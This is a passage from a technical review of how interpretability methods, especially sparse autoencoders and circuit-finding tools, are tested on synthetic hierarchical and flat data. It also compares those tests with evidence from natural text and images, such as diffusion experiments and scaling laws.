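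Absorption requires a child feature that implies its parent, so it is mainly a risk in taxonomies. In the small grammar, x doesn't imply either label, but aa and ab each imply x. If a network had separate features for x, aa and ab, an SAE could lose the unit for x, because every x is either aa or ab. The risk would be greatest in layers that still encode which synonym occurred. The later layers of trained networks often don't.

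### SAEs designed for hierarchies

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changed the training loss to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each made up of the first few units of the next larger one. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself, so the earliest units have to cover broad features. The researchers tried both fixed dictionary sizes and sizes drawn at random during training.

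Suppose the smallest dictionary in the example with p and c has one unit. If that unit is silent on p + c, as absorption requires, the squared error for this input is 2. If it adds p, the error is 1. The nested loss includes this difference, which can easily outweigh the gain in sparsity.

As a side effect, the nested loss also shifts the single unit's best direction away from p, because the unit has to make up for the missing child. With the frequencies in the four-feature experiment, and ignoring bias terms, it would point about 13 degrees away from p towards c. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the mixing of features in a dictionary that is too small "hedging". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

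Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. Their matching-pursuit SAE finds the unit whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. With units for p and c, it can reconstruct p + c by subtracting p and then finding c in the remainder. But absorption can still occur if the dictionary contains a unit for (p + c)/√2. That unit is the best match for p + c, and subtracting its contribution leaves nothing, so the parent's unit isn't selected.

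Researchers developed both methods with the help of small synthetic datasets with a known hierarchy. Costa and colleagues extended the Matryoshka researchers' code for their synthetic experiments. Comparing the two methods under more demanding conditions requires datasets with many more features.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees of 85 features each, and the other 5,504 are outside the trees. Each tree has a root and three further levels, and every feature above the bottom level has four children (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85). A child can be active only when its parent is, and its strength depends on its parent's. At most one of a parent's children can be active at a time. The benchmark's features overlap, have weak random correlations and differ greatly in frequency. About 34 are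 active at a time.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 units, fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer units than features too. They measured how well each SAE reconstructed the activations, how closely its directions matched the true ones, and how accurately its units detected the true features.

Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting them, despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, two widely used types, performed similarly to each other and fell in between.

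To find out why matching pursuit reconstructed so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. This made reconstruction worse for the other SAEs but better for matching pursuit, even as its match to the true features declined. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features. On natural activations, a researcher would see only the better reconstruction and might mistake it for progress.

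Several of the results resemble what researchers have seen in SAEs for language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of feature quality but reconstruct activations poorly, and matching-pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.
- SAE units detect concepts less accurately than supervised linear probes. On SynthSAEBench, probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974.
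- Allowing more units to be active raises recall and lowers precision.

Every feature in this benchmark is a direction by construction, as SAEs assume, so their errors here can't be due to nonlinear features. The errors could still come from the overlaps, the correlations, the shortage of units or the hierarchy.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied most of these properties separately. The Matryoshka SAEs kept their overall lead, including with deeper trees that had two children per feature and six levels below the root. One series of runs included a version without random correlations, but no run removed the trees, so it is unclear how much of the Matryoshka advantage depends on the hierarchy.

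The features outside the trees can't replace that control. The program fills the trees with the most common features first, so the features left outside are all too rare to be among the 4,096 that the SAEs would mainly be expected to learn. The benchmark may also suit the Matryoshka SAEs unusually well, because their smallest dictionary had 128 units and there were exactly 128 trees, which left room for one unit per root. The version with deeper trees also had 128 roots. Repeating the comparison with other dictionary sizes would show whether this match matters.

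### Hierarchical SAEs on image models

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE on three image encoders, whose true features are unknown. They reconstructed a hierarchy for most types by linking two units as parent and child if the parent was usually active when the child was.

Even ordinary TopK SAEs had units that formed sensible groups, but most methods produced only two levels. On the image and text encoder CLIP, Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries had only about two units below the top two levels, while a variant with nested sparsity limits had more than 1,000. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy on CLIP because similar units were rarely active together, as one would expect if the first unit removes most of what a similar unit would respond to.

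Another type, H-SAE, has a hierarchy built into its design. Its child units activated together with their parents, as intended, but were usually no more specific than the parents.

Grandien and colleagues also found a milder kind of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but were still prone to the milder kind. The method of linking units probably misses the worst cases, because it doesn't link a parent to a child if the parent is always inactive when the child is active.

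### Checking the scores themselves

In the audit of SAE scores mentioned earlier, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check three of the scores against the true features. The test covered 35 SAEs, with five types each tested at seven sparsity levels. Two other scores need natural language, so they can't be checked on artificial activations.

Sparse probing selects k latent units and trains a probe on them to detect a feature or a combination such as "A or B". Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the N units that matter most for detecting one feature and measures whether probes for its siblings still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on data in which two features always occur together. SCR then deletes the N units most associated with the unwanted feature and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

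If a score is valid, SAEs with better directions should rank higher. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the match to the true directions, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

| Score | Fewest units | Middle | Most units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for combinations of common features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP for common features (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
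| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At the standard N = 10, TPP is unrelated to the quality of the directions. Its correlation with that quality rose to 0.42 when Chanin calculated it for rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to represent, although a valid score should show no correlation there. SCR looks acceptable at N = 10, but a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At N = 500, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

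Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the benchmark with different feature frequencies or strengths. The correlation for SCR at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each variant had only five trained SAEs. All three variants kept the trees, so the audit doesn't show how the scores would change on data without a hierarchy.

Sparse probing was the most reliable of the three, but it misses some flaws in SAEs. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE detected single common features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score also doesn't depend on the directions that the units add to the reconstruction. When Chanin shuffled these directions among the units of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, its sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, a change within the noise.

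Sparse probing can miss absorption for a similar reason. In the example with p and c, the parent is present whenever either unit is active, so a probe with access to both units would detect it perfectly. On SynthSAEBench, researchers could measure absorption directly by counting how often a parent feature is active while its own unit is inactive and a child's unit is active.

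## Hierarchical against flat data as a test of interpretability methods

Feature absorption is the clearest reason to test methods on hierarchical data. An SAE recovered four features perfectly when they were independent, but no longer tracked one of them correctly once another implied it. Whether hierarchical data make a better test in general depends on what the test is for.

### What a test has to provide

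Testing an interpretability method requires a known right answer, and small toy networks trained on flat data come closest to providing one. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues consists of one matrix, with a column for each feature, and a bias. If a column's length is near zero, the network has dropped that feature. A grammar also gives researchers an exact list of variables, but a transformer trained on its strings may have millions of weights, and researchers cannot tell which latent symbols it uses just by reading them.

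The test should also reproduce the faults that interpretability methods show in real models. Hierarchical data are better for this than flat data because they can produce absorption, but a hierarchy doesn't guarantee that the faults will appear. Brill and Carlson leave open whether SAEs trained on their percolation networks show absorption or feature splitting (where one broad unit is replaced by several narrow ones as the SAE grows). They propose checking this as a test of the data model itself.

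A test can't rank methods if they all get perfect scores. Different types of SAE did score differently on SynthSAEBench, but they might also do so on a flat dataset with overlapping features and too few units.

Finally, the ranking should carry over to models whose true features are unknown. SynthSAEBench reproduced several patterns seen in SAEs on language models, which is encouraging, but without a flat version of the benchmark it is unclear whether the trees were responsible.

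### What flat toys can settle

Elhage and colleagues kept their toy model simple so that they could change one property at a time. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features x to a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

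The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can give the whole dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other. It can also point the two features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the second arrangement reconstructs both perfectly, because the ReLU removes the negative value that the absent feature would otherwise get. If both are present, they partly cancel. When each feature is present with probability p, the expected losses are:

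- One feature ignored: p/3 − p²/4
- Both features stored, with no bias: p²/3

Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, it cuts the loss to about a twentieth. Elhage and colleagues compared such arrangements for features of varying importance and found that the best one changes abruptly as the features become rarer. The trained networks changed similarly. Without the final ReLU, superposition never helps, and the network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions. The experiment therefore identifies two conditions for superposition, rare features and a nonlinearity, with no attention layers, long contexts or trees to complicate the explanation.

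With 400 features in 30 dimensions, many features formed opposite pairs, each feature getting half a dimension. Others formed triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these regular shapes are partly specific to the toy model, and say it is very unclear what generalizes to real networks.

They also studied features that aren't independent, using six features in three pairs, where the two features in a pair were always present together. When the pairs were rare, the network stored all six features, with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became more common, the two directions in each pair merged into one, (a + b)/√2. A method that finds three features in the merged network has described it correctly, even though the data contain six.

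Researchers still use toy models in this way. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a side effect of superposition that they consider a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example at a time. Simple tasks can also make proofs possible. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a minimal task and a modified transformer to study how a network learns to copy from its context. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space, and found in experiments that only three matter for the copying mechanism. The time the mechanism takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

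Toy models trained on flat data are most useful for rejecting methods. If a method can't find five independent features in a network small enough to draw, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a method can be trusted there, as the SAE that recovered four independent features showed.

### Networks with and without a shared latent

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) compared hierarchical and flat data directly. They measured three phenomena known from language models:

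- **Induction heads.** An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If A came before B earlier in the text, the head promotes B after the next A.
- **Function vectors.** A function vector is an activation that summarizes the task shown in the context. Adding it to the activations for another input improves the network's prediction there.
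- **Compensation after ablation.** When researchers remove (ablate) one component, later components sometimes contribute more to the correct answer. Researchers call this the Hydra effect.

Compensation is a particular problem for interpretability because removing a component may barely change the output even if the network normally relies on it. Researchers can check whether compensation misleads their methods by using a dataset that produces it.

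In the hierarchical data, each sequence has 16 segments of eight tokens. The generator first draws one global latent with four possible states for the whole sequence, then a local latent with 16 possible states for each segment. The first six tokens of a segment give evidence about its local latent, and the seventh is a fixed cue. The eighth depends on both latents, with 80% of the weight on the global one. The flat data have the same segments and vocabulary but no global latent, so the generator draws the eighth token from probabilities averaged over the four global states.

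Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, with one network in each pair trained on hierarchical data and the other on flat data. When they measured compensation by removing single heads, all three phenomena were much stronger in the networks trained on hierarchical data. The effect sizes ranged from 1.82 for compensation at the end of training to 4.46 for function vectors over the whole of training, and all the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When they removed whole layers instead, the difference in compensation was not significant after the correction. They suggest this is because removing a layer removes several heads at once, and the effects of those heads partly cancel.

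The effect size here is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so a value of 4.46 means the result was very consistent across training runs. It does not mean the function vectors had a large effect on the output.

### Is the hierarchy necessary?

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that their experiment establishes "the absolute necessity of hierarchy" for all three phenomena. But their flat data also give the network no reason to combine evidence across the context, because the segments are independent and earlier ones contain no information about the last token. The function vector test takes activations from the earlier segments and adds them while the network reads only the last segment. With flat data, those activations contain no sequence-specific information that helps predict the last token.

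In the hierarchical data, by contrast, every segment contains the same cue, and the token after the cue depends mostly on the global latent. A network can therefore improve its prediction by finding the earlier cues and checking what followed them, which is very close to what an induction head does. It could do this without representing the local latents.

The theory in the same paper doesn't establish necessity either. Its account of compensation starts from a formula for the probability of the global latent z, given the segments x₁ to x_m:

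log p(z | x₁, …, x_m) = log p(z) + e₁(z) + … + e_m(z) − log p(x₁, …, x_m),

where e_i(z) is the log probability of segment i if the global latent is z. Each segment adds its own piece of evidence. Under further assumptions about training, different parts of the network specialize in different pieces, so if one part is removed, the others can still identify z.

The local latents don't appear in this formula because each e_i already sums over their possible values. The evidence would add up in the same way without local latents, if the generator drew every token directly from one of four distributions, chosen once per sequence by the global latent. Training networks on such data would show whether the phenomena require several levels of latents or only one latent that all the tokens share and that can be inferred from the context.

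### The larger comparison

Rohweder and colleagues also trained transformers with 17 million parameters on two larger synthetic datasets and compared them with OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters trained on natural text. One dataset used n-grams, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The other used a hierarchical grammar that divides documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and sentences into subjects, verbs and objects.

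The network trained on n-grams developed none of the three phenomena. In the network trained on the grammar, attention typical of induction heads rose sharply after about 6,000 training steps, much as it did in OLMo-1B, and function vectors became more effective at about the same time. Compensation was stronger in this network than in OLMo-1B. To save computation, the researchers did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, so the comparison with natural text covers only the other two phenomena.

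They also tested whether the network trained on the grammar represented the parse tree. They fitted a linear transformation of the activations so that the squared distance between two words matched their distance in the tree, then linked the closest words to predict a tree. In layers 5 to 10 of 16, about 90% of the links were correct. This is strong evidence that tree distances can be read from the activations, but the shortest sentences have only three words in one of two fixed orders. Scores for an untrained network and for a rule that links neighbouring words would show how much of the 90% required learning.

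The n-gram data are an unusually weak control. After any history, token t (counting from zero) has a probability proportional to 1/(t + 1)^α, and only the exponent α varies between histories. Token 0 is therefore always the most likely and the ranking of the tokens never changes, whereas in natural text the most likely word changes constantly. With a vocabulary of 1,000, token 0 has a probability of about 61% when α is 2 and 23% when α is 1.2, the lowest value allowed.

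The grammar differs from the n-grams in another way unrelated to its tree. For each document, the generator randomly reshuffles which subjects, verbs and objects are common. Subjects make up 30% of the vocabulary, or about 300 words. The most common subject in a document accounts for about 16% of that document's subjects, but the same word averages only 0.3% of subjects across all documents. A network therefore has to infer a document's most common words from the text so far, because it can't store them in its weights.

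The two datasets differ in reshuffling as well as hierarchy, although Rohweder and colleagues describe hierarchy as the only difference. Reshuffling alone rewards learning from context. Two more datasets would separate the effects of hierarchy and reshuffling: the same grammar without reshuffling, and n-grams whose probabilities change from document to document.

### Induction heads without a tree

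Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained networks on data close to the second of these. They generated each sequence from its own Markov chain, a table of the probabilities that one token follows another. Because the table is new for every sequence, the network has to estimate it from the context. The data contain no parse tree and no latent symbols between the table and the tokens.

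If there are k possible tokens, the best estimate of the probability that j follows i is

(c_ij + 1)/(N_i + k),

where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i so far and N_i is the number of times any token has. Suppose that the tokens are a, b and c, and that a has been followed by b three times and by c once. The next time a appears, the estimates are 1/7 for a, 4/7 for b and 2/7 for c.

Edelman and colleagues found that two-layer transformers came close to these estimates by forming induction heads. In the first layer, each token attended to the one before it. In the second, the current token attended to all the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) describes this solution as averaging over those tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) cites several more studies in which transformers trained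 on Markov chains or word pairs developed similar mechanisms.

The networks also learned in stages, as networks trained on the RHM do. They first gave all tokens equal probabilities, then used the frequency of each token in the context, and finally used the frequency of each pair. When Edelman and colleagues changed the data so that single-token frequencies were uninformative, the networks learned the final solution faster, so the intermediate solution seems to have delayed it.

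Treating the table as a global latent is not enough to defend the claim about hierarchy, because that gives only one level of latents and the theory of Rohweder and colleagues requires at least two.

Induction heads can even form when all sequences share a single table. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, generated text from the frequencies of word pairs in English and controlled how often the pairs repeated. They varied two quantities:

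- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which was followed by B the first time.
- **Reliability** is the probability that B follows again.

They trained 60 two-layer transformers with different combinations of frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more. By their fitted formula, a frequency of 10% requires a reliability of about 37%, while a frequency of 1% requires about 89%.

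In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial tables. By their main measure, no induction heads formed when each token was independent of the one before, even if pairs repeated often. Grouping words into categories, the property closest to a latent symbol, made a difference only near the boundary. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only when the data had both categories and, as in natural language, a few very common words and many rare ones.

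These results help explain the failure of the n-gram network. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) points out that sequences from a fixed table of word pairs often lack consistent repeated patterns, which prevents induction heads from forming. Induction heads become useful to a two-layer transformer when each trigger word always precedes the same word within a sequence, as "Avada" precedes "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter.

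Induction heads therefore don't require hierarchical data, but the Markov-chain experiments don't show whether function vectors or compensation do. A Markov chain is probably the better first test for a method designed to find induction heads, because the chain has fewer parts and the best possible prediction is known. The hierarchical datasets are more useful when researchers want all three phenomena in one network, for example to check whether compensation causes a method that removes components to miss an induction head.

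### The data's variables and the network's variables

Even when a dataset is perfectly controlled, knowing the tree behind it isn't enough to determine which variables or algorithm the network uses. Suppose we apply two interpretability methods to a transformer trained on the small grammar, and only the first finds a variable for the latent symbol y. The first method would score higher against the grammar, but the second would be correct if the network had memorized the table of 16 strings.

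The earlier experiments show that this is a real possibility. Transformers trained on one grammar can carry out two different algorithms with identical outputs, and changing an SAE unit that tracked a grammar's counting variable almost perfectly had no effect on the output. Flat data have the same problem, as the merged pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy model illustrate, but that model's single matrix is much easier to check than a transformer.

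Interventions are the most direct way to narrow the gap. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses interchange interventions, which run the network on one input while replacing some activations with those from another. The test of swapping x for z in the small grammar is an example.

Passing such tests doesn't mean researchers have found the whole algorithm. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that computes 3x + 2 with three components, only one of which is supposed to affect the output. Interventions on that component can all give the expected results even if the other two also affect the output. To rule this out, researchers also have to intervene on the components they believe are irrelevant.

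### Networks with known circuits

Another way to close the gap is to choose the network's algorithm instead of discovering it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) do this with *Tracr*, the compiler mentioned at the start. One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. For the input xacx, a feedforward layer first marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. An interpretability method applied to this network should find those two steps and nothing else.

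Each variable in a compiled network has its own directions, at right angles to those of every other variable, so the network has no superposition. Lindner and colleagues introduced superposition by training a linear map to compress the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. But Gupta and colleagues point out that compression leaves the network's structure unchanged, including any components that are all zeros. They argue that compiled networks are too unlike trained ones to be relied on for adjusting interpretability methods.

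InterpBench tries to combine a known algorithm with realistic weights. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement programs that Tracr can compile. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to particular components of a new transformer and trained it with three losses:

- The first rewards correct answers.
- The second rewards the right response when an interchange intervention changes an assigned component.
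- The third penalizes any change in the answer when the intervention changes an unassigned component.

Without the third loss, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. With it, the 16 main networks reached 100% on both kinds of intervention in validation data. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights were also distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's weights were.

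On the benchmark, ACDC, which uses interventions to find the connections that matter, did significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no clear difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, but ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly.

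Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these simple networks won't give faithful results on large language models, but their own results suggest an exception. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained until they were perfect on the interventions. The small gradients could explain why two of the gradient-based methods did badly. Failure on an easy case doesn't count against a method if the test has removed something the method could normally rely on.

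The known circuits also depend somewhat on the kind of intervention. Only components inside the circuits mattered when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, but some outside components also mattered when they set activations to zero. This may mean the circuits aren't entirely correct, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable because it can put a network in a state it never normally enters.

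Each InterpBench network performs only one task and has too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs. Combining InterpBench's training method with a grammar could help. For the small grammar, researchers would assign some activations to the first latent symbol, some to the second and some to the label. They would run the network on aaaa, replace the activations assigned to the first latent symbol with those from caaa, and train the network to answer 1, as the grammar requires. Replacing any unassigned activations in the same way should leave the answer at 2.

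A method that found no x in such a network would be wrong about both the network and the grammar. A larger RHM would give an SAE many more latent symbols to find. Researchers would still need to study ordinarily trained networks to find out which of those symbols gradient descent trains a network to represent when the loss doesn't require it.

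## Whether the findings hold for natural text and images

With natural text and images, researchers can only check what a hidden tree would imply for things they can measure, such as how fast a model's loss falls as it gets more data. A match is evidence for a tree only to the extent that data without one would give different results.

### How many photographs a classifier needs

In the Random Hierarchy Model, a deep network needs about n_c·m^L examples to learn to classify, where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of rules per symbol and L the number of levels. Cagnetta and colleagues used this formula as a rule of thumb for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They assumed three levels and between five and 15 rules per symbol, which gives a range of 1,250 (10 × 5³) to 33,750 (10 × 15³) examples. They trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on subsets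 of CIFAR-10 and found the range comparable to the number of examples modern networks need.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed values:

| Levels (L) | 5 rules per symbol | 10 rules per symbol | 15 rules per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 33,750 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 100,000 | 506,250 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 1,000,000 | 7,593,750 |

Three levels is not an obvious choice for the photographs, which are 32 by 32 pixels. If each level of the tree divided a square into four smaller squares, reaching single pixels would take five levels, and the estimate would be at least 31,250. A tree with three levels reaches 1,024 pixels only if each symbol produces about ten others.

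Cagnetta and colleagues did not measure m or L from the photographs, and almost any amount of data from a few hundred examples to a few million would have fitted some choice of m and L. The agreement therefore shows only that a hierarchical model is compatible with the amount of data that networks need. The formula also assumes that all rules are equally common. If they aren't, there may be no single training set size at which a network learns the task.

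### Regenerating images from noise

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, provide a more specific test. They generate a new image by starting from pure noise, but researchers can also add a limited amount of noise to an existing image and let the model remove it. The resulting image may share some features with the original.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, calculated what should happen to RHM data in this experiment. Since the rules are known, belief propagation gives the exact probability of every symbol after noise has been added. In a simplified version, each noisy token still points to the correct symbol with probability p, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other symbols. Averaged over random rules, the probability of the correct parent is then

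p′ = (p^s + f·r·(1 − p^s))/(p^s + f·(1 − p^s)), with r = (m − 1)/(mv − 1).

The term p^s is the probability that all s children are correct. Any other group of children is permitted with probability f and, if permitted, is a synonym of the correct group with probability r. Applying the formula again gives the probability one level higher.

In a grammar with 32 symbols per level, eight rules per symbol and pairs of children, f = 1/4. If p is 50% for the tokens, it rises to 58% at level 1 and 68% at level 2. If p is 20%, it falls to 17% and then 13%. The threshold is about 29%. In a deep tree, the root is therefore either almost certain or no better than a guess, and a small increase in noise can turn near certainty into a guess. The threshold exists only if s·f is below 1, since otherwise even slight uncertainty about the tokens grows at each higher level.

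The probability of recovering the original tokens, however, changes gradually. Above the threshold, the regenerated string should therefore usually have a new root but still contain some of the old low-level symbols. The survival of low-level symbols is the more surprising part of this prediction, because earlier researchers had concluded from images of faces that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

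Sclocchi and colleagues tested the prediction on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. They added noise to each photograph, regenerated it with a diffusion model that receives no class labels, and compared the original and regenerated images by their activations in a trained image classifier. As they added more noise, similarity in the classifier's output dropped sharply about halfway to pure noise. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to local details, declined smoothly and was higher than in the output after the drop. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. With more noise, it became a butterfly with the leopard's black spots.

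The classifier's layers are only a stand-in for the levels of a tree. To check the measurement, the researchers trained a convolutional network on a seven-level RHM and compared its activations in the same way. The curves for the early and late layers crossed, as they had for the photographs.

Data that consist of separate clusters, with no parts, can also change class suddenly. Sclocchi and colleagues argue that such data can't reproduce the survival of details after the class changes, so the surviving details are better evidence of composition than the sudden change. But a flat attribute model might keep the details too. If class and texture were independent, and texture affected the pixels more strongly, the texture could survive a change of class.

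The theory also assumes an ideal denoiser that knows all the rules. This assumption isn't entirely unrealistic, because Favero showed that diffusion models can learn such grammars from a number of examples that grows only as a power of the size of each example.

### Which parts change together

If data has a tree structure, tokens should also change in blocks, because replacing a latent symbol can change everything below it. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues predicted in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) that these blocks are largest at the noise level where the root becomes uncertain. With less noise, only low-level symbols change. With more noise, so little of the original remains that separate parts change almost independently.

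To measure block size, they recorded whether each token changed, added up the covariances between all pairs of tokens (including each token with itself), and divided by the sum of the variances. The result is 1 if tokens change independently and k if they change in perfectly coordinated blocks of k. On a nine-level RHM, the measured block size peaked when about 30% of the tokens were masked, which was also when the root became unrecoverable.

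For natural text, the researchers masked tokens in 300 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each and used a diffusion language model to fill them in. Isolated words changed when few tokens were masked, and clusters of words changed together as more were masked. The distance over which changes were correlated peaked at seven to eight tokens when about 60% were masked, then declined. For ImageNet photographs, which they divided into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, this distance peaked at 60% to 70% of the way to pure noise, close to where the image's class changed.

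As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues analyzed random fields whose values are correlated over long distances but have no hidden tree. In these fields, the distance over which changes were correlated kept growing until the original was completely lost, with no peak in between, so long-range correlations alone are not enough to produce the peak. The control also represents an alternative account of images, in which noise erases fine detail first and coarse outlines last. They consider this account complementary to the hierarchical one, because it describes the geometry of pixels while the hierarchy describes the content of the picture.

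The evidence for text is more limited than for images. Seven or eight tokens is the length of a phrase, and the measure of block size included only tokens at most ten positions apart. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the structure of paragraphs or documents. Smooth random fields are also very unlike text. Data generated from n-grams would be a closer control, because neighbouring words would depend on one another without any tree. The theory also can't predict where the peak should be in natural data unless the rules are known.

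### Predicting how fast the loss falls

The most precise numerical test concerns scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as it gets more data, parameters or computation. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the rate for data from two measurements of the text:

- The entropy of the next token falls towards a limit as the model sees more context. With n tokens of context, the remaining gap is proportional to n^(−γ).
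- The correlation between two tokens n positions apart is proportional to n^(−β).

The argument compares signal with noise, as in the RHM. With P training tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations are about P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n, of size about n^(−β), is detectable if it exceeds this noise, so the model can use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use all the context within that distance, its excess loss is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

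Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fitted the measured exponent to the lowest losses reached with any context length, beginning with the smallest training sets:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
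| β (correlation) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first five training set sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all sizes in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data with an exponent of 0.185, and about 140 times as much with an exponent of 0.141. The predictions agree well with the measurements, although the measured exponent for TinyStories drifts downwards as the fit includes larger training sets.

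The researchers also plotted a separate learning curve for each amount of context, and the curves collapsed onto one another when rescaled using γ and β. For up to 12 tokens of context, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss did, which supports the assumption that models quickly learn to use the context within reach.

Some of the inputs are less certain than the agreement suggests. Counting every possible context is impractical, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of their largest trained models. For WikiText, they used only the first three points of the curve, because the models hadn't converged for longer contexts. The correlations in WikiText also don't follow a single power law, and the value of β comes from distances of up to 32 tokens. With the available data, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. It is not known whether the law holds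 for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens.

In an RHM, each extra level multiplies the distance between tokens by s, divides their correlation by m and multiplies the excess loss by f. This makes β equal to ln m/ln s and γ equal to −ln f/ln s, so the new formula reproduces the exponent found earlier for transformers on RHM data. But the derivation doesn't use a tree, so the formula would make the same prediction for any other source of text with the same two power laws.

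The measured values don't fit the RHM well either, although the model helped researchers find the form of the law. By these formulas, to match the exponents of TinyStories, a binary RHM would need about 1.8 rules per symbol and 2.3 symbols per level, far too few for English.

Other theories also predict power laws. Some attribute them to skills or facts whose frequencies follow a power law, so that models learn the common ones first. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found power-law scaling for random walks on graphs, even without an explicit power law in the data. A power-law learning curve is therefore not evidence of hierarchy. The work of Cagnetta and colleagues differs because they predicted the exponent without fitting it to the learning curve.

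### Translations inside language models

Translations have the most similar representations in the middle layers of both Doshi and colleagues' theoretical network and OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained language model tested on English and Polish sentences. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because researchers had already observed the pattern in multilingual models and Doshi and colleagues built the theory to explain it.

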